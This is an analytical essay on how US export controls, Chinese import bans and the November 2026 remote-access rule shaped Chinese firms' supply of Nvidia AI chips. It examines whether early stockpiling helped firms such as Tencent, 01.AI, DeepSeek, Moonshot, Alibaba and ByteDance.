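Since the H20 ban, the US government, the Chinese government or Nvidia itself has blocked most legal supply of Nvidia's main AI chips to China. The US government said later in 2025 that it would approve H20 sales, but by December it had allowed only limited quantities, according to IFP. In the same period, Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, another cut-down Nvidia chip, apparently to make companies use domestic chips.

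The H200 might have changed this. On January 15, 2026, the US government began reviewing licence applications for some chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) applies this policy to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 falls under both limits.

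The conditions were strict:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders.
- A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before export.
- The buyer had to screen its own customers, including those using the chips remotely.

The rule kept the presumption of denial for sales to Chinese-owned companies outside China. A firm such as ByteDance could hope to own H200s in China, but it still had to rent the chips it used in data centres abroad.

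IFP had expected Chinese companies to buy many H200s, partly because China had no competing chip and Beijing had not restricted the H200. Beijing then withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. That would have been enough to give twelve latecomers 50,000 chips each, as many as the early buyer in the example above had. The H200 also has better memory than the early buyer's H800s.

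Nvidia closed this route from the supply side by halting H200 shipments. A November 2026 story carried by ChinaTechNews.com links the halt to a tougher company policy after Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive. Huang returned on November 23, but the board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Kok and colleagues that he expects Nvidia to "double down on compliance".

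Chinese companies have turned to less suitable Nvidia chips in the meantime. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have bought workstation chips, including the RTX Pro 6000D, for simpler work. If this is the same chip that IFP calls the RTX 6000D, China's import ban has either lapsed or never fully worked. Companies have also reportedly ordered more than two million of the upcoming RTX Pro 5500 for delivery after 2026, though Chinese regulators are questioning whether the companies need them.

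Chinese chipmakers now provide most of the new supply, but not enough to meet demand. China Money Network puts domestic supply in 2026 at 3.5 million AI chips, including about a million made abroad, against demand for more than five million. Zakaria counts the average Chinese chip as about 0.37 of an H100. At that rate, 3.5 million chips add about 1.3 million H100-equivalents in one year, six times the computing power of all the A100s, A800s and H800s that China bought legally.

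### How much capacity Chinese firms use abroad

Estimates of Chinese firms' overseas computing capacity agree more closely on its size than on its share of the total. The Institute for Progress projected in October 2026 that Chinese firms would have access to about one million H100-equivalents abroad at the end of the year. Zakaria's earlier estimate was almost the same, though with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. He considers it the most uncertain part of his count. The biggest unknown is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American cloud company Oracle operates for ByteDance.

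| Estimate | Capacity abroad (H100-equivalents) | All compute available to Chinese firms | Share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 37% |
| Hutong Research | no figure | no figure | about 30% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2026 | about 1 million | 4.6 million | 24% |
| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | about 32% |

The 24% comes from a Wall Street Journal report that 정 (2026) summarises in Korean in *중 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*. One million divided by 4.6 million is 22%, so the published capacity figure is presumably rounded down.

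Chinese chipmakers' output in 2026 accounts for about 1.3 million of the gap between the two totals, 2.8 and 4.6 million. Different estimates of smuggling explain much of the rest. Zakaria counted 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, while the Institute for Progress attributes 22% of its total, or about a million, to smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate through 2025, 660,000, is between the two. The two studies may therefore agree more closely than they seem to, although the smuggling figures are very rough.

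The early stock is small compared with these amounts. The 100,000 A800s that four Chinese tech giants were due to receive in 2023 have about as much computing power as 32,000 H100s, or 3% of the capacity abroad. Before the new US rule, the Institute for Progress expected that capacity to grow by 1.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, which would have given Chinese firms the equivalent of those 100,000 A800s every week.

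A single rental contract could provide more computing power than all the chips bought before October 2023. China Money Network reports that Tencent agreed to rent 100,000 GPUs from Oracle in Southeast Asia. If these are B300s, and each counts for at least as much as a B200 does under the new US rule, the contract covers about 227,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 217,000 for the older chips.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). People in the data-centre industry told the magazine Caijing that many Chinese firms train models abroad and run them in China (华尔街见闻, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*).

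These firms no longer needed their early stock to keep up with the growth of training runs. They could use it for inference, where old chips lose value more slowly.

### When the new supply stops

The early stock's share in the formula falls because A grows. If A stops growing, the share stops falling, except as chips are gradually lost. If the firm loses some of A, the share rises. Suppose the fast-supply firm had rented half of its 300,000 added H100-equivalents abroad and lost access to them after three years, which the November 2026 rule could cause. Its early stock would rise from 13% to 22% of its compute, and its advantage over an equally affected latecomer would rise from 1.14 to 1.29 times.

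The firm would be no better off. It would have 150,000 fewer H100-equivalents, and its H800s would be worth more only because everyone had less computing power. It would also keep running old chips that it had planned to retire.

For China as a whole, the rise would be smaller. The A100s, A800s and H800s make up about 4.7% of the Institute for Progress's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents, before any deduction for wear. Removing all the capacity abroad would raise that share to about 6%, or from just under 10% to about 13% with the H20s included. Early purchases would still be a small part of the total, so most firms would depend mainly on the Chinese and smuggled chips they acquired later.

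The older Nvidia chips are worth more than these percentages indicate if Chinese chips remain difficult to train on. Eugene Lee, the Hong Kong engineer, told Nikkei Asia in 2025 that running out of H100s and H800s could seriously hinder the training of advanced models. He said this before rented capacity grew and Huawei released newer chips, but his warning would become relevant again if Chinese firms lost capacity abroad.

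A shortage of Chinese chips could also last for years. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main limit on Huawei's output and estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. These estimates suggest that Chinese firms couldn't quickly replace the capacity they rent abroad. However, the percentages are low partly because Nvidia produces so much, so Huawei could still add substantially to the Chinese total.

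### Whether Tencent kept its lead in H800s

Early purchases did not fix how firms ranked in computing power, since Tencent did not stay ahead of ByteDance. Martin Lau said in 2023 that Tencent had been the first to order the H800, and ByteDance lost its order for almost 70,000 A800s that autumn.

By 2024 the two companies were buying at the same rate. The research firm Omdia estimated that each bought roughly 230,000 Hopper chips that year, more than any company except Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). Nvidia could not legally sell them H100s or H800s by then, so most of these were probably H20s. If so, each company added the equivalent of about 34,500 H100s.

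Equal purchases shrink a firm's percentage lead without reversing it. Suppose Tencent began 2024 with 40,000 H100-equivalents and ByteDance with 20,000, figures chosen only for illustration. Adding 34,500 to each would have brought them to 74,500 and 54,500 by the end of the year, cutting Tencent's lead from 100% to 37%. The Omdia estimate is compatible with a lasting lead for Tencent, although it shows that ByteDance had no trouble matching Tencent's purchases once a new chip was on sale.

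Later evidence suggests that ByteDance has more computing power than Tencent, though none of it is a direct count of their chips. ByteDance outspent Tencent in 2024, reportedly sold it chips, and has the large Oracle cluster in Johor. However, Tencent has its own contract with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs.

*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, September 2026) estimates that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and that one company leases a fifth of it. The paper says this tenant, the biggest, "files no 10-K", the annual report American companies must publish. That fits ByteDance, which isn't listed on any stock exchange, but it doesn't settle which company it is, because Tencent doesn't file one either. Leased capacity also measures electricity and buildings, so it is weak evidence of which chips are inside.

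Tencent's early H800s probably gave it an advantage for a year or two at most. ByteDance had the money to catch up by buying H20s and renting chips, and seems to have done so. A firmer answer would require counts of each company's installed chips, but Epoch AI's data on chip owners lists Chinese customers only as a single group.

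## What the early buyers did with their chips

Tencent's early lead in H800s was valuable only if the company used the chips well. A firm that stocked up early can train its own models, sell chips to latecomers, or let latecomers use its chips in return for rent or shares. Chinese firms have done all three, with very uneven results.

### 01.AI stopped before its chips ran out

Kai-Fu Lee's start-up 01.AI is the best-documented case of a small firm deliberately buying chips ahead of a ban. In November 2023, weeks after the second cut-off, Lee told Bloomberg that it had "stockpiled a lot of Nvidia chips", enough for 18 months, according to Shilov in *Chinese AI Firm Stockpiled 18 Months of Nvidia GPUs Before Export Ban*. By that estimate, the stock would have lasted until about May 2025, but Shilov pointed out that 18 months means little unless we know how large the planned models were. In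 early 2024, 01.AI was also looking into rewriting its software for Chinese chips, which Lee expected to be painful, according to Liang and Howarth in *Kai-Fu Lee predicts overhaul of China's AI industry*.

01.AI's open model, Yi-34B, beat Meta's Llama 2 in some areas, and the company was valued at $1 billion within eight months of its founding. But in mid-December 2024, 13 months into the 18, it broke up the team that ran its computing systems and the team that did pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a model. TechNode (2025) cites a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that 01.AI laid off both teams entirely and that Alibaba then offered them jobs. Lee described it as a reassignment, with some staff joining a laboratory that 01.AI runs jointly with Alibaba.

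Lee gave cost as the reason in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*, an interview from January 2025. He said that only tech giants could afford to train super-large models, and that 01.AI would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning, its 2024 model. The company later gave up its own large language models and built its products on DeepSeek's free ones, according to The Decoder. 01.AI's entire 2024 revenue, a little over 100 million yuan, would have bought about 1,400 A800s at the price the big firms paid in 2023. So 01.AI stopped competing to train the largest models for lack of money, when its chip stockpile should have lasted another five months.

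The makeup of that stock is unclear. Lee also said in the January 2025 interview that 01.AI trained its models through cloud services: "We don't own GPUs, so it's impossible for us to sell them." The company may have disposed of its chips by then, or the 2023 stockpile may always have been capacity reserved with a cloud provider, which Lee described loosely.

Rai (2024) reports in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* that Alibaba, an investor in 01.AI, had added H100s to the company's stock, and that Lee said his models had been trained on H100s "legally brought into China". The H100 was never freely sold there, so Lee may have meant H800s, which 01.AI also used, or the chips may have arrived by a route that broke no Chinese law. 01.AI had secured computing power before a deadline and still dropped out, and a much larger competitor controlled part of its supply.

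### Tencent had enough chips and started again anyway

Tencent had the money that 01.AI lacked, and in 2023 it said it had one of China's largest inventories of AI chips. A year later it trained its main language model, Hunyuan-Large, on newer H20s. It used older chips for smaller projects. Gupta and colleagues found that Tencent ran its experiments for HunyuanDiT, an image generator released in May 2024, on A100s and even older V100s. Tencent hasn't said how it used most of its H800s. It may have used them to train models that it never described in detail, or to choose advertisements and recommend videos, which also takes a lot of computing.

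Sun reports that in November 2025 Martin Lau told analysts Tencent had enough GPUs for its own needs, and that the chairman, Pony Ma, said in the same results that the company was upgrading Hunyuan's team and architecture. From February 2026, Tencent rebuilt its systems for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Lau later said that the company had rebuilt the Hunyuan team from zero and reached China's first tier in less than a year, according to a commentator's account of Tencent's November 2026 earnings call (卫夕指北, 2026, *小微日活3000万*).

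The new team released a major version about every two months, ending with Hy4 in November. Tencent (2026) ranks Hy4 among the world's leading open models. According to Tencent's results announcement, Hy4 also came first among Chinese models in the Agent Arena ranking at its release. But the Hunyuan team says in Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* that Hy4 still has significant room for improvement.

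If Lau was right that Tencent had enough chips in late 2025, something else was holding its models back, most likely people and software. The recovery also came with heavy new spending. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier, and 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) calculates that the company also prepaid about 86 billion yuan for computing power. Much of this spending came too late to help train Hy4. Still, the new staff, systems and spending leave little of the recovery to be explained by chips from 2023.

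### DeepSeek and Moonshot

DeepSeek got the best results of any early buyer. It reported in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) that it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s. That number is small, though it covers only the final run and excludes earlier experiments. The A800s that four Chinese giants were due to receive in 2023 averaged about 8,000 H100-equivalents per firm, nearly four times the computing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek needed good chips, but several richer firms had enough hardware for a run of this size and did not produce a comparable model.

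Moonshot, a latecomer that mostly rented chips, had no early stock. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion weights, of which it uses about 104 billion for each token. Within days Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion weights, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. Alibaba was far better equipped. Caixin Global (2025) reports that its cloud division had more than 230,000 Nvidia chips and 450,000 Chinese ones by the end of 2024. Moonshot still kept pace with it in model size, which is a fair guide to how demanding the training was, though a poor one to the model's quality.

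Moonshot has not disclosed how many chips it used or which type. 腾讯科技, a news outlet that belongs to Tencent, guesses that it had several thousand Hopper-class chips and no large installation of Nvidia's newest systems. The outlet says changes to the model's design and better engineering made training nearly 2.5 times as efficient. The US government, however, says that Moonshot bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and also rented from foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026). If that is right, Moonshot got its computing power late and partly through banned purchases, but still without an early stock of its own.

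### How much four cases can prove

01.AI and Tencent show that an early stock doesn't guarantee a leading model, but three early buyers are too few to show whether it improves the odds. If an early stock doubled a firm's chance of building a leading model within two years, from 30% to 60%, there would still be about a 35% chance of at most one success among the three. If the stock made no difference and each firm's chance stayed at 30%, the probability of that result would be 78%. That only DeepSeek succeeded is therefore some evidence against a large effect, but not a strong reason to stop believing in one.

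The arithmetic also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats the three firms as if they differed only by luck. Tencent had many other uses for its chips. 01.AI had investors to satisfy, while DeepSeek was backed by a hedge fund and didn't need to sell anything soon. A fair comparison would need two firms with similar money and staff, only one of which had bought early, but nobody has found such a pair.

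Moonshot, the only latecomer of the four, is also a weaker counterexample than it looks, because in its first years it could use chips that another company had bought before the ban. It paid for them partly with its own shares.

### ByteDance's sales to its rivals

A latecomer can buy chips directly from an early buyer. According to the Caijing report, which ByteDance denied, Tencent bought about 2 billion yuan's worth of GPUs, mainly H20s, from ByteDance in the first quarter of 2025, and Alibaba also bought some. Chen's summary of the report gives no amount for Alibaba.

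If the report is correct, the sale was modest. Two billion yuan was about $274 million, enough for some 23,000 H20s at $12,000 each, or 3,400 H100-equivalents. That is a tenth of what Tencent probably added in 2024 through ordinary purchases. The sale was worth 2% of the 100 billion yuan stock of chips that Caijing attributed to ByteDance. If ByteDance charged more than Nvidia did, it sold fewer chips than this estimate.

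Nvidia could still legally sell H20s to Tencent that quarter, but they were scarce, and Tencent wanted computing power for its chatbot, Yuanbao, so it paid ByteDance to get chips sooner. An early stock can therefore be valuable even before a ban takes effect, if the wait for Nvidia's chips is long enough.

The prices of summer 2023 show how the gains from such a sale divide. Take a firm that had bought 10,000 A800s at the big firms' price of 72,000 yuan each and, in early July, sold 2,000 of them at a dealer's price of 100,000 to a firm that had none:

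- The seller receives 200 million yuan for chips that cost it 144 million, a profit of 56 million, and still has 8,000 chips.
- The buyer has 2,000 chips that it can use at once, but has paid 56 million yuan more for them than an early buyer did.

Measured only in chips, the early buyer's advantage shrinks from 10,000 against nothing to 8,000 against 2,000, but part of it has turned into money. That part lasts longer as cash, which doesn't go out of date when Nvidia releases a new chip. Calculating ByteDance's profit, if it made one, would require knowing the price per chip.

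ByteDance may have been willing to sell chips to its rivals because it had ordered more than it could install, or because they offered a high price. Refusing would also have achieved little, because Tencent and Alibaba could wait for Nvidia or pay another dealer. Resale lets an early buyer profit from rivals like these but gives it little leverage over them.

In 2026, Tencent could have resold computing power at a profit but at first chose not to. According to 卫夕指北, its managers said on the second-quarter call that they would not resell capacity they had paid for in advance a few months earlier, although it would now sell for over 30% more. Tencent had reserved this capacity recently, so it had nothing to do with the cut-offs of 2022 and 2023. But it shows that a firm can profit by committing early in a shortage even when it is not anticipating an export ban.

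### From hoarding to renting out

A company can't use its chips while it is renting them out. In November 2025 Tencent was still keeping scarce chips for itself, even though this slowed the growth of its cloud business. According to Caijing, ByteDance also kept most of its computing power, offering less than 10% to outside customers through its cloud division, Volcano Engine. Both firms evidently thought most of their chips were more valuable to use than to rent out.

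Tencent changed how it allocated its chips in 2026. Pony Ma opened the third-quarter call by saying that the company had assigned more computing power to GPU leasing and to "model as a service", in which customers pay to use models that run on Tencent's chips. Cloud revenue growth rose from 21% to 35% in one quarter.

智东西 reports that Tencent's GPU leasing revenue rose by more than 30% from a year earlier, while 卫夕指北 gives the same percentage as growth from the previous quarter, a rate that would nearly triple revenue in a year (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9). The quarterly figure seems more likely, because Tencent's managers listed leasing among the main causes of faster growth in its cloud business. If leasing had grown by only 30% over the year, it would have grown more slowly than the cloud business overall and could hardly have sped up that growth.

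卫夕指北 suggests two reasons for the change. Tencent's new AI products had cost it about 15.2 billion yuan in operating profit that quarter, and investors were worried about the return on this spending. Tencent had also learned to serve more users with the same chips, which can leave it with some to spare. One executive, James Mitchell, described the recent increase in the number of tokens a fixed set of GPUs can generate as transformative.

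None of this shows which chips Tencent now leases out. Some may be H800s from 2023, but its early stock can now supply only a small part of its leasing business. Alibaba is the better example of an early buyer that rented out its chips while they were still among the best in China.

### Alibaba's stake in Moonshot

Alibaba Cloud had placed large orders for A800s and H800s before the 2023 cut-off and kept the chips in data centres in China and Southeast Asia, according to Futu's *Alibaba leverages cloud business to become a leading AI investor in China*, a repost of a 2024 Financial Times article. In November 2023, Alibaba still cancelled a plan to list its cloud business on the stock exchange, citing US chip restrictions. Someone close to the company told the newspaper that Alibaba wanted to earn money from its chips before Nvidia's next generation, which it would not be able to buy, made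 them less valuable.

Start-ups needed these chips and had little cash. In February 2024 Alibaba led a $1 billion funding round for Moonshot and put in $800 million, just under half of it as credits for its cloud. Pandaily's *Alibaba Reveals Investment Details in Moonshot AI*, citing Alibaba's annual report, puts the stake at about 36%. If the credits bought shares at the same price as the cash, Alibaba received about a sixth of Moonshot in exchange for computing time.

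According to the Financial Times's sources, in such a deal Alibaba puts the money for the start-up's computing into an escrow account, where a third party holds it for that purpose. As the start-up trains its models on Alibaba's servers, the money returns to Alibaba, which can count it as revenue. Alibaba also gets shares in the start-up and keeps the chips.

The true cost to Alibaba is the electricity, the wear on the chips and the revenue lost from other customers who would have paid for the same computing time. That lost revenue could be large in a shortage. Nearly $400 million in credits would have been enough to buy almost 40,000 A800s at the big firms' 2023 price, although a renter gets the use of far fewer chips for that sum.

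Alibaba's backing of start-ups may also have left its own Qwen team short of chips. Zhou Chang cited a lack of computing resources when leaving the team, six months after the Moonshot round. Nobody has shown that Moonshot was using chips that Qwen needed, but a chip can't train a start-up's model and Alibaba's at the same time, and by then Alibaba also had stakes in Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI.

The offer attracted the start-ups because money alone couldn't get them the same computing power. One Chinese AI scientist told the Financial Times that "providing compute is actually more valuable than cash", since a cluster of 10,000 GPUs was so hard to find. This is the strongest evidence that an early stock of chips gave its owner an advantage that wealth alone did not. An investor without chips could have offered Moonshot $800 million, but Moonshot would then have had to look for the chips itself.

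Wealth still mattered a good deal. Foreign investors such as Tiger Global had backed the previous generation of Chinese AI companies. Many had since pulled back, and start-ups depended on a few domestic internet companies, which made it harder for the start-ups to negotiate cloud prices. More than half of Alibaba's investment in Moonshot was cash. Other companies traded things besides chips. Xiaohongshu, a social media group, offered start-ups more traffic for their products in return for shares.

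### Better models or a stronger hand

Buying chips early seems to have given companies bargaining power more reliably than it gave them better models. Among the early buyers, only DeepSeek quickly used its chips to build a leading model, and it did so with fewer chips than its larger competitors had. Alibaba acquired a third of Moonshot partly in exchange for computing time. It also gained from 01.AI's retreat, because it was already supplying that company with chips and went on to make job offers to the people who had trained 01.AI's models.

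This power worked on start-ups but hardly at all on other giants. Tencent, for example, could pay ByteDance's price in 2025 and keep competing with it. Even over start-ups, the power had limits. Alibaba owned a large stake in Moonshot, but Moonshot still found chips abroad and released K3 a few days before Alibaba could show its own model of that size. Alibaba profits as a shareholder if Moonshot does well, but it also helped equip one of the strongest competitors to its own Qwen models.

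## Whether the form of the rule decides if buying early helps

Moonshot could build K3 without relying on Alibaba's chips because it had found others abroad. On November 19, 2026, a US rule made it much harder for every Chinese firm to use chips abroad, including firms that had reserved foreign capacity months earlier. Firms that got H800s into China before October 2023 could keep them, but firms that rented chips in Malaysia before November 2026 may lose access, it seems because the two rules restrict different things.

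The first three cut-offs, in 2022, 2023 and 2025, restricted shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the October 2022 rule as "restricting certain exports to China". An H800 that reached a Shenzhen data centre in September 2023 needed no new US licence to keep running in November.

Renting chips abroad was a separate matter. In 2009 the Bureau advised that export rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity through the cloud, and it repeated this in 2014, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy H100s and rent them to ByteDance, even though nobody could ship the same chips to ByteDance without a licence. The new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments,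 according to Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.)

### How the 2026 rule works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to computing power by controlling the chips that provide it. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip if it knows the chip will go to a data centre that gives Chinese firms significant computing power. A foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo.

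Chips that a data centre already owns can also fall under the rule. Suppose a Singapore data centre bought H100s in 2024 to serve local banks. It now needs a licence before it switches more than the permitted amount of computing power to Chinese customers. If it was already serving them above that limit when the rule came out, even under an older contract, it must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

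The limit is 12 million TPP, which is about 758 H100s or 2,400 A100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which total 32.4 million TPP, so a similar training run abroad would now need a licence.

Whether an operator needs a licence can depend on whether its data centres are counted together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that share resources and balance their work as a unified whole. An operator that gives Chinese customers 500 H100s at each of two sites provides 7.9 million TPP at each, which is below the limit if the sites are separate. If they are linked, the total is 15.8 million, which is above it.

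It is less clear whether an operator must add up the compute it rents to different Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to compute for "companies", while Wiley Rein writes of "an entity". If three start-ups each rent 300 H100s in the same building, their combined compute exceeds the limit, although none exceeds it alone. The Bureau is taking comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster recommends that the industry comment on both the limit and how compute is counted toward it.

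The rule has an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users. This favours ByteDance, which can keep using foreign chips to recommend TikTok videos. Moonshot has no comparable business.

Licences are also possible, since the Bureau will review applications case by case.

### The rush to reserve capacity

Chinese firms had some warning. Before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that officials were completing it. A scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, then made action by Washington more likely. US officials reportedly suspected a former Megaspeed executive of being a Chinese spy, a claim Beijing has rejected, as Chan notes.

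Chinese AI firms rushed to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared the spy scandal would lead to tighter rules, Reuters reported on November 12. The Business Times' version of the story, *China AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity amid spy scandal* (2026), describes firms from a major cloud provider to small laboratories considering reservations.

These firms had only a week before the rule took effect, but reserving chips faster would hardly have helped them. A firm that signed a contract on November 13 for a service starting in December had nothing running when the rule came out, so its data centre needs a licence before the service can start. Without a licence, a firm that had been using rented chips since the spring can count on them only until February 17, so starting early gains it at most 90 more days of use. By contrast, the owner of an H800 delivered the day before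 the October 2023 cut-off had been able to use it for more than 1,100 days by the time the new rule took effect.

Firms that were already renting could still have an advantage over those that were only planning to, if the Bureau grants licences for existing services more readily than for new ones.

Chinese firms could also lose remote access sooner than the rule requires. Morrison Foerster warns that the Bureau makes "significant but contestable" claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese firms this access. An operator worried about past deals might want to end its Chinese contracts early.

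### What happened to firms that had committed early

Tencent had committed a lot of money before the rule. According to 卫夕指北, it went from net cash of 146.9 billion yuan at the end of March 2026 to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan at the end of September, mainly because it had paid for computing power in advance.

On November 18, the day before the rule took effect, Martin Lau told analysts that everyone in China now had fewer advanced chips to use, "no matter when you actually started leasing" or building capacity abroad. Eastmoney's *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值 已通过国内供应链增加算力* (2026) reports that he expected Tencent's next model to take longer.

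James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said on the same call that the company was withdrawing from some of its prepaid computing contracts because of the recent changes. Tencent may recover some of the money in later quarters, but not the training time it had planned to buy. If those contracts include the capacity it declined to resell at a profit a quarter earlier, keeping that capacity cost Tencent the profit.

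In November 2023, Lau cited Tencent's early order for H800s as the reason investors need not worry, but in 2026 he said that an early start made no difference. The later statement is more credible because executives have an incentive to sound well prepared when they speak to investors.

Still, it suits Tencent to say "everyone," because the word leaves open whether Tencent lost more than its competitors. Firms differ a good deal in how much computing power they rented abroad. DeepSeek, for example, reportedly kept its training in China.

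The news from other companies is weaker evidence because it mostly concerns capacity that did not exist yet. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said on November 19 that the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding its data centres, according to Kok and colleagues. The paused $480 million loan was for chips that a Malaysian data centre had not yet bought for ByteDance's use.

A rule that covered only shipments could also have stopped that purchase. The Bureau now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, unless the recipient's ultimate parent is American. This requirement may also explain why two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia. Oracle is American, so it may not need this licence to send chips to its cluster in Johor, but it still needs a licence to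 give ByteDance more than the permitted amount of compute.

Only Tencent's contracts come close to showing that a firm lost computing power it had already secured, and Tencent has not disclosed how much capacity they covered or whether the chips were running. A stronger test will come in February, when operators without a licence must decide whether to keep serving their Chinese customers.

### When an early purchase is safe

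The four rules suggest that early buying protects a firm if the chips arrive before the cut-off and the rule does not restrict their use afterwards.

| Cut-off | Chips already in use | Chips ordered but not delivered |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 (A100, H100) | Owners kept them | Firms lost them but could soon buy A800s |
| October 2023 (A800, H800) | Owners kept them | Firms lost more than $5 billion of orders |
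| April 2025 (H20) | Owners kept them | Firms lost about 70% of the business Nvidia had expected over six months |
| November 2026 (renting abroad) | Operators need a licence within 90 days | Operators need a licence before they start |

The January 2026 policy on the H200 falls between the two kinds of rule. Approved firms in China could have kept the chips, but the screening conditions in the Federal Register would have limited who could rent the chips from them.

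Smuggled chips don't fit the principle. US rules forbid their export to China, so they should be the least safe purchase, yet Chinese firms appear to be running smuggled chips equivalent to several hundred thousand H100s. They can do so because the chips are in China, where the US government can't easily find them or switch them off.

The location of the chips also explains why the 2026 rule seriously threatens renters. An operator in Malaysia that loses access to future American chips can't expand or replace its equipment, so it has a strong reason to drop its Chinese customers. The rule covers data centres "wherever located", which read literally includes those in China, but an operator in Beijing that already can't import the best Nvidia chips would lose little from a ban on future exports.

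Continuing US leverage over the company running the chips therefore matters more than whether a rule covers shipment or use. A foreign operator with no plans to buy more American chips might keep its Chinese customers, but this would be risky because the Bureau says it may respond to evasion by adding foreign companies to the Entity List.

Owning chips doesn't guarantee continued access to them if they are abroad. Lau's remark covered capacity that Chinese firms had built outside China as well as capacity they had leased. The chips Alibaba Cloud placed in its Southeast Asian data centres before 2023 could be less secure than identical chips it kept in China, even though it bought them all under the same rules.

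Firms may still be able to rent chips on a small scale. A firm could rent 700 H100s in each of ten data centres and stay under the limit in all of them, if the Bureau accepted them as separate. Training a large model this way would work poorly because the chips must constantly exchange results. But each site could run a model for users independently, so rented chips would lose less of their usefulness for inference than for training.

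Renters also keep the models they have already trained. Moonshot can keep offering K3 even if it loses access to the foreign chips it used, as long as it has other chips to run the model for its users. A firm that rents gains most from an early start by finishing a training run before the cut-off.

### Are old chips in China worth more again?

Chips in China have become more valuable because competitors may lose the chips they keep abroad. Suppose two firms each have 100,000 H100-equivalents. The first keeps 80,000 in China and the second keeps 20,000 there. If both lose everything abroad, the first firm goes from having the same computing power as the second to having four times as much.

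This is a good objection to the idea that the 2026 rule made early buying pointless. It also fits Benjamin Ho's forecast that early investors in Chinese data centres will do best in the coming shortage. An old H800 is available now, while buyers of the newest Chinese chips have to wait.

However, the example does not depend on when the first firm bought its chips. Its 80,000 H100-equivalents could be H800s from 2023, H20s from 2024 or Huawei chips from this year. Even if China lost all its computing power abroad, the A100s, A800s and H800s it bought legally would make up only about 6% of what remained. Most of the benefit would go to firms that bought later but kept their chips in China.

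Old Nvidia chips could gain more value than other chips in China because they are useful for training. Tencent's managers said Chinese chips can now handle inference efficiently and that they had seen no harm to the cloud business so far. A firm in that position could serve its users with Chinese chips and return its H800s to training, the work most at risk from the new rule. Tencent has not said it will do this, and a few thousand H800s from 2023 would not replace a large cluster of newer GPUs abroad.

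A start-up that has to rent can use an H800 in a competitor's data centre only if the competitor is willing to share it. If Moonshot loses its chips abroad, Alibaba's bargaining power over it will grow again, whether the chips Alibaba offers date from 2023 or 2026.
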